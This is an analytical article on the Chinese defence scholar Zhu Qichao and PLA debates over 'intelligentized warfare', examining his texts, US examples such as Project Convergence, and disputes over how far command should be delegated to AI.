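# Zhu Qichao on intelligentized warfare and how AI changes armed forces

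## Zhu Qichao and the idea of intelligentized warfare

Zhu Qichao (朱启超) is a Chinese defence scholar who writes on how artificial intelligence changes war and national security. Zhu works at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and directs the university's think tank on strategy for defence science and technology. Zhu joined the debate over "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) early, in January 2017. Chinese military writers use the term for the form of war they expect next, in which AI will be as central as information technology is now.

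Foreign analysts follow this debate because China keeps its military AI programmes secret, and articles by officers and scholars are among the few pieces of public evidence of what the PLA intends. This evidence is imperfect because a writer may be describing what the PLA is building, what the writer would like it to build, or what the Americans are building. Zhu's background, position in the system, and intended audience for each text therefore matter.

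### Post and institution

Zhu's current title comes from the author line of *AI Empowerment of National Security*, a 2025 journal article. When the state newspaper China Daily ran Zhu's *AI and the next revolution in military defense* (2017), Zhu was instead director and professor of the Center for National Security and Strategic Studies, also at NUDT. In *人工智能武器成“香会”讨论热点*, an interview for the Chinese-language Global Times, 郭 (2024) introduced Zhu as a research fellow (研究员) of the think tank. Either the think tank directorship is recent or the reporter used Zhu's academic rank.

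The think tank, in Changsha, Hunan province, studies foreign armed forces, among other subjects. *美军人工智能技术发展态势* (杨, 梁 and colleagues, 2024), by four of its staff, examines the strategy, project spending and research output of American military AI, and concludes that the United States still held a relative lead in top-level and original results. Zhu's own articles draw on American programmes in much the same way.

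NUDT is mainly a place for engineers. It descends from a military engineering institute founded in 1953, the first of its kind in the People's Republic, according to a recruitment notice, 中国军号's *你的“梦中情校”已就位* (2026). In December 1983 its engineers completed Yinhe-I, China's first computer able to run a hundred million operations a second (黄, 于 and 张, *轮椅上“跑出”的加速度*, 2026). That article profiles an NUDT researcher who works on mathematical proofs that military software does what it should.

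In 2017, the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces, created the university in its present form by merging the old university with several other military colleges, including schools of international relations, communications and electronic engineering. It also added a research institute from its own equipment department. The commission kept the new university under its direct control, according to 席 (2026) in *国防科技大学校长调整*, a report on the university's change of president.

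Two other PLA institutions produce much of the writing on future war. The Academy of Military Science (AMS) is the PLA's research academy and has traditionally worked on strategy and doctrine. The reforms of the 2010s also made it the lead institution for the PLA's scientific research, and it now has institutes for unmanned systems and AI. The National Defense University teaches senior officers, and staff at its colleges for joint operations and national security wrote some of the best-known early definitions of intelligentized warfare. NUDT has the technical knowledge but is not responsible for doctrine. An article by Zhu gives the informed view of a scholar inside the military system, but it is far from being policy.

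Two other people named Zhu work on related subjects. One is the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, whose article on AI and command drew press attention in August 2026. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) reported on it alongside a second article from the same journal, written partly by NUDT scholars, so the two Zhus are easy to confuse. The other is Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, a civilian institution in Beijing.

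### Three forms of war

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into mechanization (机械化), informatization (信息化) and intelligentization (智能化). *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these as successive phases that often overlap.

The ideas of mechanized and informatized warfare rest on a theory of what wins wars, which Iida's *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* finds in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, published by AMS. The book names materials, energy and information as three elements of war. In mechanized warfare, an army wins with materials and energy, using tanks, ships and aircraft to destroy people and equipment. In informatized warfare, information becomes critical. Forces of different kinds fight jointly because they share a picture of the battlefield, and a cyberattack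 can paralyse an enemy's chain of command without physically destroying anything. In intelligentized warfare, machines also make some of the judgments.

Air defence illustrates the three stages. In mechanized air defence, a crew with a truck-mounted gun sees an aircraft, aims and fires, and the improvement over earlier war lies in the engine and the gun. Informatization adds radar and a data network, so that every battery receives the aircraft's position within seconds and a commander can choose which one fires. With intelligentization, software sorts the incoming tracks and picks the targets, and it may also give the order to fire, since a person could be too slow. Iida reports that three writers, led by Yuan Yun of AMS, proposed in 2019 that AI should hold command authority in air and missile defence, except in politically sensitive cases.

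In the PLA Daily interview *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路* (李, 李 and 程, 2026), the AMS researcher Zhang Shuangxi described the second of these steps more simply. Older information technology solved the problem of passing information quickly, Zhang said, while intelligent systems can form judgements of their own. In Zhang's example, machines once stored and sent weather data while scientists worked out the forecast by hand, but now a system can run from sensing through decision to action. This oversimplifies the history, since weather services were computing forecasts by machine decades before the present wave of AI, but it shows what Chinese writers mean by the change, which is a shift in who, or what, interprets the data.

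In practice, the PLA is working on all of the phases at once. According to 黄 and colleagues, the shift from mechanized to informatized forces began at the end of the last century. Yet in his speech to the 2017 Party congress, Xi Jinping, who leads both the Party and the armed forces, still set 2020 as the deadline for completing basic mechanization and making progress on informatization. CSET notes that he also told the PLA in that speech to speed up intelligentization. A Chinese unit can therefore be replacing old vehicles, joining a data network and trying out AI software in the same year.

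Intelligentized warfare is also the latest in a series of official labels. Masaaki Yatsuzuka traces them from leader to leader in a 2019 commentary for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. Under Jiang Zemin, after the Gulf War showed what American high technology could do, the PLA prepared for "local wars under high-tech conditions". Under Hu Jintao, this became local wars "under conditions of informatization". The labels changed as weapons changed, and the model often came from foreign armed forces. Yatsuzuka calls China a follower of American and Russian trends in this field and points to a PLA Daily commentary of December 2017 that cited both countries' robotics plans as a warning.

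Many of the theorists hold that technology decides the form of war. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University, whom Iida quotes, trace this idea from gunpowder through the steam engine to AI. They argue that each invention changes weapons, then formations and methods, and finally war itself. The idea has Marxist roots. An October 2026 article in the PLA Daily (解放军报), *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, opens with Friedrich Engels on how technical advances force changes in the way armies fight, often against their commanders' will. PLA writers differ on whether AI brings a clean break from informatized warfare or only a higher stage of it.

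### Translating 智能化

In the Chinese word 智能化, 智能 means intelligence in the sense of mental ability, not spying, and also appears in 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". The suffix 化 marks a process, like "-ize" or "-ization" in English. "Intelligentized" translates both parts and matches "mechanized" and "informatized", though English speakers would not otherwise use the word.

"Intelligent warfare" reads better than "intelligentized warfare", and Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) use it in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a report from the American research organisation CNA. But it loses the sense of a process, and readers new to the subject may take it to mean war fought cleverly. The English digest *military AI key to future wars*, which summarises an article by Shi Haiming, another NUDT scholar, describes AI as making the military "smart".

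NIDS publications have used two of these terms. Yatsuzuka wrote "intelligent" in the 2019 commentary, and Iida wrote "intelligentized" in a 2022 journal article. Both quote nearly the same definition by Li Minghai of the National Defense University, which describes a war fought with networked weapons on land, at sea, in air and space, and in several less tangible domains. One of those domains is "intellectual" in Yatsuzuka's English and "cognitive" in Iida's. "Cognitive" is the usual term for operations aimed at the minds of leaders and commanders, a meaning that a reader of Yatsuzuka's version could miss entirely. Iida's paper also mistakenly prints the Chinese characters for "intelligentized warfare" where it first mentions "informatized warfare".

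Definitions of the word also vary in scope. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines intelligentization as the use of weapons systems based on AI. CSET defines it more broadly, as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence. The broader definition fits Chinese usage better, since much of the debate is about command and decision-making.

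### From AlphaGo to the white paper

Discussion within the PLA picked up after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Go is a strategy game with too many positions for a machine to search through, and the result was hard to ignore for officers who think of command as an art. The China Daily article of June 2017 opens with AlphaGo's victory over the Chinese player Ke Jie the week before. Zhu took that victory as a sign that AI would be central to the next technological and industrial revolution.

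By then Zhu had already written for a military audience about what AI would do to war, in an article with Wang Jingling and Li Daguang that the PLA Daily published on 23 January 2017. NIDS dates the appearance of the term "intelligentized warfare" in Chinese papers and newspapers to around that year. Debate suddenly became active after Xi's speech to the Party congress in October.

The government took up the term on 24 July 2019 in *China's National Defense in the New Era*, its first defence white paper since 2015. In the earlier paper, it had said only that war was evolving faster towards informatization. In the new one, it repeated this and added, in words quoted by Yatsuzuka, that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It cited the faster spread of AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things into military use, and weapons that were becoming more precise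 over long range, stealthier and less dependent on crews.

Yatsuzuka reads the "on the horizon" clause as evidence of a certain level of consensus in the PLA on preparing for intelligentized warfare, but adds that it was unclear how far the PLA had worked out the difference from informatized warfare. That reading seems about right, since the clause gives no date and names no weapon. The January 2017 article appeared about nine months before Xi's speech and two and a half years before the white paper, which makes Zhu an early voice but does not show that the article influenced either text.

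The PLA Daily still used the term "military intelligentization" in October 2026, in the article that begins with Engels. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the newspaper's long-standing assurance that AI cannot replace commanders has come into question.

### Zhu's texts and their readers

Zhu's confirmed public record on the subject comes to three articles and one interview.

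| Date | Text | Co-authors | Outlet and likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2017 | Article on AI and war, in Chinese | Wang Jingling, Li Daguang | PLA Daily, the PLA's newspaper: officers and soldiers |
| 5 June 2017 | Zhu, opinion article in English | None | China Daily: mainly foreign readers |
| June 2024 | 郭, interview in Chinese | Not a text by Zhu | Global Times: the general public |
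| 2025, issue 9 | Zhu, journal article in Chinese | None | 人民论坛·学术前沿 (*Frontiers*), the academic edition of *People's Forum*: scholars and officials |

The first is the most directly relevant to the debate on intelligentized warfare. It reached English-language readers through *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese military AI that cites it. Zhu wrote it with two co-authors, so readers can't tell which sentences are Zhu's.

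The English article has a different tone. Zhu warned China Daily's readers that AI would make future wars "more precise, quicker and crueler", and that unmanned systems would spare the soldiers of advanced states but could put civilians in more danger. Zhu added that after a drone disaster it would be hard to say whether the pilot, the programmer, the procurement officer or the commander was to blame. Zhu proposed talks between think tanks, cooperation in areas such as disaster warning, and an international law on AI weapons. Zhu may well believe all this, but it is also what a Chinese state newspaper would want foreigners to read, and Zhu wrote little in the article about what the PLA should build.

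Zhu gave the interview at the Shangri-La Dialogue, the yearly security conference in Singapore, and told 郭 that the growing use of AI on the battlefield was irreversible and that the world faced a new military revolution. Most of the examples came from Ukraine and from Replicator, the Pentagon's plan for large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. Zhu said the plan was meant to make an opponent use up expensive munitions. Because the reporter chose what to quote, the interview is better evidence of which themes Zhu raises than of how much importance Zhu would give each one.

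The 2025 article is the longest of the four and the only one in an academic journal. It covers national security as a whole, including military command, intelligence work, border monitoring and the protection of infrastructure. An unofficial English translation is available on a site called the Marxism Research Network, which does not name the translator. The phrase "intelligentized warfare" does not appear in the translation. Where Zhu discusses how war is changing, the terms used are "algorithmic warfare" and confrontation in the "cognitive domain". The translation is good enough to follow the argument, but the exact wording may be the translator's, so the Chinese text in issue 9 is the authoritative version.

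## How Zhu expects AI to change command, operations and forces

Zhu's fullest account of what AI does is in the 2025 article. The article covers more than war, so a passage on decision-making may apply to a ministry or a border force as much as to a military headquarters. In Zhu's view, earlier researchers treated AI either as a tool for doing security work faster or as a new threat, and neither approach explains how AI changes the way a state governs its security or the balance of power between states. The military passages appear in several places, but together they trace the path of information from sensors, through a decision, to a gun or an unmanned vehicle.

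### Data and sensing

In Kania's paraphrase, the January 2017 PLA Daily article *Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare*, by Zhu, Wang and Li, treated data as the strategic resource of the information age, which gains value as AI lets people mine it for insight. Kania adds a forecast that China would hold 30% of the world's data by 2030, but doubts that volume alone is decisive, because the PLA may struggle to collect and share data on its own forces and those of its opponents. For example, software for recognising American destroyers needs pictures of those ships, which even a vast store of shopping records can't replace.

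Kania also cites an article with the same title and date on the website of Xinhua, the state news agency, but credits it to Li Daguang alone. She uses it as a source for three uses of AI: intelligent unmanned weapons, support for command decisions, and the extension of human stamina, skill and intellect. If the two articles are the same text, this list comes closest to outlining what Zhu expected in 2017, though the ideas may have been Li's.

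By 2025, Zhu is more worried about having too much data. The 2025 article's solution is data fusion, in which software combines satellite images, social media metadata, published material and other sources, and looks for connections. *Army Tests New All Domain Kill Chain* (2020), from the American trade news site Breaking Defense, gives an example. A blurry photograph, an indecipherable radio transmission and a faint radar image may each prove nothing, but together they can pinpoint a target. Specialists in different fields used to piece such clues together by hand. Zhu says AI makes analysis several times more efficient than traditional methods, but does not say how anyone measured this.

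Zhu's main example is Gotham, a data analysis system that the American company Palantir developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to connect databases that US intelligence agencies kept apart. Zhu says Gotham takes live feeds from sensors and satellites, combines text, coordinates and images in one display, and produces threat maps and projections of how a plan might unfold. Zhu adds that Palantir's software helped Ukrainian forces identify targets by comparing images from satellites, drones and social media. Zhu offers little evidence of how much difference the software made, and gives no figure for Gotham. For Ukraine, Zhu quotes Palantir's chief executive, who was describing his own company's product when he likened the power of such systems to that of tactical nuclear weapons against conventional ones.

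### From advice to decision

Zhu's case for using AI in decisions starts from three human limits. People can absorb only so much information, so too many reports overwhelm them. Reports also change on the way up, because each office in a bureaucracy filters what it passes on. A scout's "bridge probably intact" can reach headquarters as "bridge intact". Zhu thinks computer networks have not solved this problem and have in some ways made it worse. Finally, leaders rely on past experience and group consensus, so they repeat the same errors. Zhu calls the combination a "bounded rationality trap", after the social-science term for decisions made with limited information, time and attention.

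In Zhu's three-tier remedy, data drive the process, algorithms work out the best option, and humans supervise. Zhu contrasts this with older decisions, which relied on expert experience and a little data analysis, and expects machine learning to find patterns that people miss and to avoid groupthink. But the scheme leaves some of the original problem in place, because the supervisor can still absorb only so much information, and software that chooses what appears on the screen adds another filter. Zhu also concedes elsewhere in the article that neural networks can hide systematic bias, so a headquarters might replace a known bias with one it cannot detect.

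For decision support, Zhu cites Deep Green, a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that was meant to combine past and present data and offer a commander the best options. Zhu says DARPA launched it "in recent years", but it dates back to at least 2008, the year of a conference paper and a news article that Kania cites. Chinese specialists knew it well by 2016, when Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University analysed it at length in a lecture. Zhu says the project has since become a Pentagon "Intelligent Assistant to the Chief of Staff", without saying when or how. Deep Green shows that the American military wanted such a tool almost two decades ago, but it is poor evidence of what AI can now do for a commander.

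Zhu then makes the stronger claim that in certain settings intelligent systems have gone from auxiliary tools to "decision-making subjects", meaning the parties that act. The English translation earlier uses the same phrase for human decision-makers prone to groupthink, so Zhu is giving intelligent systems the role those people had. Zhu's two examples are automated threat blocking in cyber operations and "dynamic troop deployment" in military command.

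Blocking a network intrusion is very different from moving troops. Software that blocks an intrusion has to act before anyone could read the alert, so people set the rules beforehand and review the results afterwards, and they can usually undo a wrong block. Zhu has some evidence for this kind of automation in the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest whose 2024 semifinals sought fully automated systems for finding and repairing software flaws. Moving troops takes hours or days, which leaves time to ask a commander, and a mistake can cost lives. Zhu names no armed force that has let software move troops.

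Whether a machine can be a decision-making subject under human supervision depends on what "supervision" means. The machine only proposes actions if a person must approve each one, but it decides most of the time if a person watches and can step in. Zhu does not choose between these meanings. Iida found that PLA writers expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become the norm, and Zhu's three tiers fit that expectation. His description of the machine as a "subject" is harder to reconcile with the PLA's position that commanders stay in charge.

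### A worked example: Project Convergence

Zhu's most detailed military example is Project Convergence, a series of US Army exercises that began in 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The Congressional Research Service (2021) describes the project as a yearly programme of experiments with technology and equipment that ends in an exercise or demonstration. Zhu says the exercises focused on four AI systems that help form a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The table shows what each system does, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), Breaking Defense's *Project Rainmaker* and the earlier Breaking Defense article.

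| System | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Rainmaker | Data from Army systems with incompatible formats | The same data in full, in a form other systems can read |
| Prometheus | Satellite data from a ground station | Likely targets, to a shared digital map |
| SHOT | A target list, weapon ranges and performance, and human priorities | A plan that matches weapons to targets, to the artillery's fire-control network |
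| Firestorm | Threats on the shared map, terrain and available weapons | A recommended weapon for each target, to an operator who can send the order |

In one engagement on 23 September 2020, satellites in low orbit photographed the battleground and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state. Prometheus combined the data and identified a target, which appeared on the operators' map. Firestorm recommended a long-range cannon, the operators approved, and the cannon fired at the target 40 kilometres away. An Army official told C4ISRNET that Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to check its targets.

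The four systems did not form a single chain. SHOT and Firestorm do much the same job, and the Army had tried SHOT separately, with live artillery in Germany. Rainmaker is a "data fabric", a set of common standards for moving data between systems. An older targeting message might identify a target only as "a tank", while Rainmaker can add that the tank carries countermeasures, which affects the choice of weapon. In the 2020 exercise, Rainmaker passed test data between two headquarters, and Breaking Defense reported that other systems handled targeting for live weapons. The Army was still preparing Rainmaker for the next exercise when Munoz (2021) wrote about it. Zhu's description of it as an AI system is loose, but an Army general also called it "an AI program" in The National Interest's *Rainmaker*.

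Zhu says the systems cut the time from discovering a target to hitting it from several hours to less than one minute. Army officials told C4ISRNET that the time had been 20 minutes and was now 20 seconds, depending on network quality and the number of relays. If "several hours" means three, Zhu's starting point is nine times the Army's. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, who headed Army Futures Command, also compared "less than 20 seconds" with "tens of minutes". Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* (2020) reported a similar aim, to go from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

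The hours in Zhu's figure may come from looser American statements. In the U.S. Army's *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes*, another general promised kill chains of "seconds – not minutes, not hours". CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026, after Zhu's article, that AI tools could turn processes of hours or even days into seconds, though he was writing about targeting in general. CSET also reports that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting aid, did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Zhu is therefore right that AI speeds up targeting, even though his figure for this exercise is wrong.

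The timings also end at different points. The one in C4ISRNET's report ends when the Army orders a weapon to engage, Murray's when the artillery opens fire, and Zhu's when the target is hit. A long-range gun fires a shell at roughly a kilometre a second. Even if the shell kept that speed, it would need 40 seconds to cover 40 kilometres. A real shell slows down and follows an arc, so with 20 seconds of targeting the total would be more than a minute. The translator may have written "hit" where Zhu meant "strike", but the English sentence goes beyond what the Army claimed.

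These were also demonstrations on the Army's own range. Roque (2020), who watched the September event for the defence publication Janes, reported multiple misfires. The Army has continued the series, and DVIDS's *Army and industry align common data baseline* (2026) described plans to test a new command system with a whole division in July 2026.

Project Convergence gives little support to the idea of a machine as a decision-making subject. Brigadier General Ross Coffman told C4ISRNET that the AI located targets and a human then decided to shoot. Army officials called humans the ultimate decision-makers in the U.S. Army's *The most important thing the Army is doing*. But the human role could be small. Operators could accept Firestorm's advice with a few clicks, and Breaking Defense (2020) reported that Firestorm sometimes aimed vehicles' weapons at the enemy. The U.S. Army's *Army to build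 on results from first Project Convergence exercise* says that Firestorm "tasks the shooters". An operator with seconds to judge each recommendation may approve nearly all of them, in which case the formal right to refuse gives the operator less control than it seems to.

### Unmanned platforms and force structure

Zhu expects unmanned platforms to move from remote control to a "scenario-adaptive" mode, in which they change their behaviour as the situation changes. Zhu also expects platforms built for one task to take on several.

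Zhu's examples mostly concern how widely armed forces use these machines. Zhu cites Autonomous Warrior, an exercise in which the United States, Britain and Australia deployed more than 30 types of unmanned system for reconnaissance, strikes and logistics. Zhu also cites the Vision 60, a four-legged American robot with a rifle and software that detects targets. Zhu says it can replace soldiers in military tasks but does not say who decides when it fires. Neither example shows a machine adapting to a changing battle.

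Project Convergence includes a better example, which Zhu leaves out. A Gray Eagle drone carried a payload called Dead Center, which processed sensor data on board and could identify a threat without sending the raw data back to a command post. This is far from a drone choosing its own tactics, but it removes one step in which the drone depends on its operators.

Zhu has less to say about how forces should be organised. The main evidence is a South Korean plan to form 90 "AI combat pilot units" by 2028, with unmanned platforms for street fighting and mountain warfare. "Pilot" here appears to mean trial units, not aircrew. Zhu does not say how large these units would be, how many people they would need or who would command them. Zhu also gives little detail to support the wider inference that AI is redefining how national security bodies organise themselves.

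The 2025 article names no PLA unit, weapon or exercise, and nearly all its military examples are American. Its recommendations for China are about technology and institutions, and don't cover how to reorganise a brigade. Zhu wants China to make its own advanced chips and algorithmic frameworks, and to have civilian and military developers work together on needs that users identify.

Zhu argues that AI widens the gap between countries that lead in the technology and those that depend on others for it, but also gives a rising country the chance of "overtaking on the curve", a Chinese driving metaphor. Zhu also argues that algorithms have themselves become weapons, citing the US Defense Department's adoption of the term "algorithmic warfare" in 2017, and sees an advantage in algorithms as the new high ground after air and sea superiority. Project Maven, the American programme behind the term,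 had the more modest purpose of processing drone video. Zhu's reading is a forecast about war, which the American term alone does not prove.

### Failures and remedies

Zhu expects problems at every stage. Agencies that do not want to pool their data can use federated learning, in which each trains a shared model on its own records and sends back only the adjustments, or gradients. Zhu warns that the gradients can leak information about those records. In the decision stage, the danger is the "decision black box", a system whose reasons for an output nobody can inspect. A commander who cannot see why the software recommends one plan over another may also miss a bias in the software. When several autonomous systems interact, they may behave in ways nobody predicted, even if each worked properly in its own tests.

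Zhu also describes an "algorithmic governance paradox", in which AI makes security decisions more precise but its opacity threatens the usual ways of holding officials responsible. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, lists a similar problem among the Army's unanswered questions: whether AI can speed up targeting while human oversight preserves accountability.

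Zhu's technical remedies include explainable AI, formal verification and algorithms that resist interference. Explainable AI methods show which inputs led to an output. Formal verification, in which NUDT has its own specialists, uses mathematics to prove that software meets a written specification. It suits a rule such as "never fire inside this zone" better than "pick the right target", because a proof covers only what someone has managed to write down. Proofs about large neural networks are also hard to obtain. Algorithms must resist interference in war because an enemy will jam sensors and feed them false data.

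For regulators, Zhu proposes graded supervision, with controls that depend on where the AI operates, and a "negative list" for core areas of national security. In Chinese regulation, a negative list usually sets out what is forbidden or restricted and leaves the rest open. Zhu does not say what should be on it, or whether any weapon or command decision belongs there. Zhu also wants audits of algorithms, ethical review, and a controlled way to test new technology. An audit might establish how a system failed, but Zhu still does not say who should be held responsible for the failure, a problem Zhu raised about drones in China Daily in 2017.

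Zhu wants China to work through the United Nations to control the military use of AI, and to use talks with the United States and Europe as "buffer zones" for managing risk. Zhu also recommends technical security cooperation through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, in which China is a leading member. The 2025 article calls for international rules on AI but does not repeat Zhu's 2017 proposal for a law on AI weapons.

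## Where Zhu's views stand in Chinese military debate

Hardly anyone in the PLA argues that AI will leave war much as it is, and Iida found no author who did in a survey drawn mostly from articles from 2018 to early 2020. PLA writers disagree about how much command to hand to machines, whether AI creates a new form of war, and how far bad data and unreliable software will hold it back. Zhu writes most about command and least about whether the form of war is new.

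### Can AI take over command?

The usual answer in the PLA Daily is no. Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles, from January 2018 to June 2026, for language assigning the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. The number of AI articles with such language rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The total number of AI articles also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share with this language grew from about one in 21 to one in 16. Lim acknowledges that these counts cannot show what officers privately think, but the Central Military Commission controls the newspaper, and its editors have kept publishing such statements.

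The argument behind it is mostly about responsibility. Lim cites a 2025 article arguing that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Better software would not remove this objection, because even a machine that always chose well could not stand trial or lose its post. Other writers base their case on human ability, an argument that could weaken as AI improves. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces, whom Iida cites, says that machines cannot surpass human creativity and flexibility.

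Writers who want to delegate more to AI tend to cite the speed of battle. Dong Jianmin argued in 2019 that battlefield information changes faster than a human brain can follow, so decisions that rest on the commander alone come too late. Yuan Yun and colleagues, who proposed giving AI command authority in air and missile defence, set limits by level of command. In tactical actions such as these, AI would choose targets and permit attacks. In campaign planning, it would take over part of the work of selecting targets, assigning tasks and allocating resources. At the strategic level, people would keep control of personnel, the start and end of fighting, and weapons that could kill on a large scale.

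Some writers go further. Li Minghai imagined that neural networks might one day make strategic decisions with no human involved. Takagi found that PLA Daily articles from 2023 described three phases, in which language models would first help commanders find comparable wars in history, then draft whole operational plans, and eventually dominate decisions from planning through combat. The case for this forecast rested partly on exam results, such as a score above 90% of candidates on the American bar exam. These results are weak evidence about command because exams have fixed questions and no enemy trying to deceive the candidate. PLA Daily also publishes assurances that commanders will have the final say.

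Zhu's "decision-making subject" places Zhu among those who would delegate decisions to AI, though Zhu keeps a human supervisor. One of Zhu's two examples, automated blocking of cyber threats, is tactical network defence, which Yuan would also hand to AI. The other, troop deployment, falls largely at the campaign level, where Yuan would transfer authority only in part. Zhu does not distinguish between these levels, or say whether the proposed "negative list" would reserve decisions to start a war or use nuclear weapons for people.

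The word "subject" may sound less daring in Chinese than in English. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, a PLA Daily article of 24 November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng use 主体, the usual Chinese word for "subject" in this sense, to mean whoever does the understanding in war. They say this was once the individual commander and is becoming a combination of human and machine, in which machines do the quantitative work, such as identifying an enemy commander's habits from large amounts of communications data, and people make the qualitative judgements. Zhu's phrase, however, is about who decides rather than who understands the battlefield.

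Zhang and Meng also disagree with Zhu's view that algorithms should work out the best option. They argue that a fight has so many variables that the best option keeps changing, so a commander should weigh the odds and costs of several plans and accept a satisfactory one. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who coined the term "bounded rationality", which Zhu uses, drew much the same conclusion about how people make decisions.

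Official statements for foreign audiences are firmer. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that people must remain in charge of military AI (由人主导). He objected to giving algorithms the power of life and death and to letting AI influence war decisions "excessively", a word that allows for some influence. The ministry's English version adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, a clause missing from the Chinese. The human supervision Zhu describes fits the Chinese wording, but a machine that moved troops on its own authority would be hard to reconcile with it.

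Two articles in China Military Science, a leading defence journal, put more weight on automation. According to Сизов, who reported on both in August 2026, the general who heads the Army Engineering University wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time in one article. In the other, scholars from that university and NUDT propose strengthening joint human-machine decision-making, with algorithms that help commanders process information and draw up plans. The general's wording is close to Zhu's, while the scholars' is more cautious. But Сизов was writing in Ukrainian about a Chinese journal, so the difference between "automate" and "help" may come partly from translation.

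Lim sees a political side to the dispute. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. That left only Xi and a career discipline inspector on the Central Military Commission. The PLA is therefore losing experienced commanders while insisting that they are irreplaceable. Lim argues that the purges and the turn to AI both come from Xi's distrust of the army's competence. This is plausible, but Xi was already calling for faster intelligentization in 2017, so the turn to AI can be explained without the purges.

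### A new form of war or an extension of the old one

Li Minghai, who sees a clean break, ties each form of war to how people produce things. Farming societies fought with spears and swords, industrial ones with tanks and aircraft, and information societies fight for control of information. Li expects another form of war once AI takes over the brain's work of calculation.

Wang Li, who works for a state electronics company, instead calls military intelligentization a continuation and development of informatization. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering accepts that AI is a kind of information technology but thinks it could still transform war, depending on how far it develops. Iida attributes the split partly to different forecasts of AI progress. Authors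 who expect AI to match human intelligence soon tend to see a break, while those who expect gradual progress see continuity.

Two civilian academics make a more detailed case for continuity. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, call AI an "enabler" (赋能器) of existing informatized forces. They begin with the single fighting unit. Training a fighter pilot takes about five years and costs $3 million to $11 million, whereas an air force can copy a trained AI pilot into every new aircraft.

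Cheap units then change how the network copes with losses. An informatized force depends on key nodes such as command centres, radars and air bases, and it stops working when it loses enough of them. A swarm of drones can share the same jobs, so the survivors carry on after losses. Numbers also add firepower. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, fighting strength grows with the square of the number of units, so doubling the number of drones quadruples their strength. Jia and Wang call this growth exponential, but it is quadratic. AI also speeds up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the faster side can leave its enemy unable to keep up.

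Jia and Wang think all of this improves networked war without replacing it, because AI works through existing sensors, data links and weapons, and large forces will still depend on headquarters and bases. They therefore expect "informatized war based on intelligent units", and say it is inaccurate to compare the change with the move from mechanized to informatized war. They criticise writers who infer a revolution in command from AlphaGo alone. Zhu's China Daily article drew an even broader conclusion from the same program.

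Part of their argument is dated, because it describes neural networks that did well at bounded tasks with clear rules, and language models now handle many tasks that lack both clear bounds and clear rules. Their point about AI's dependence on sensors and communications holds up better, since even a more capable model needs data on where the enemy is.

Zhu's wording suggests that AI is bringing a new form of war. The title of the January 2017 article describes AI as opening the door to intelligentized warfare, and in 2024 Zhu spoke of a new military revolution. But Zhu does not argue against those who see continuity. Project Convergence, the main military example in the 2025 article, fits Jia and Wang's view better, because the US Army was adding AI to an existing network of satellites, headquarters and guns.

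Zhu also helped bring an American version of the argument into Chinese. In 2019, Zhu and others translated a book by the analyst Paul Scharre, which Jia and Wang cite for the view that war is moving towards unmanned combat led by autonomous weapons. Translating the book does not mean Zhu shares that view.

The evidence from doctrine is mixed. The National Defense University publishes its own *Science of Military Strategy*, separate from the AMS book of the same name. Mayer (2025) writes in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the 2020 edition makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and treats AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions. Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, quotes almost nothing from the book and cites another scholar for the point about centralized decisions. Zhang and Meng expect less centralized command, with soldiers,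 drones and lower headquarters keeping the force working after a strike on the command post. CSET reported in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and kept its definitions vague on purpose, so the word "codifying" in Mayer's title is probably too strong.

Iida expected an official document, such as a Party congress report, to show whether the debate had settled. Xi used "intelligentization" three times at the 2022 congress, by Takagi's count. Takagi also says, mistakenly, that the concept was absent from the 2017 congress.

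Xi set out the current direction at a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026. According to Xinhua, he called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology, further work on networked information systems, and the gradual building of an "intelligentized military system" (智能化军事体系). Xi put AI and the information network in the same sentence, which both sides of the debate can accept. Xinhua's report contains no ruling on what a machine may command, though Xi insisted on the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces.

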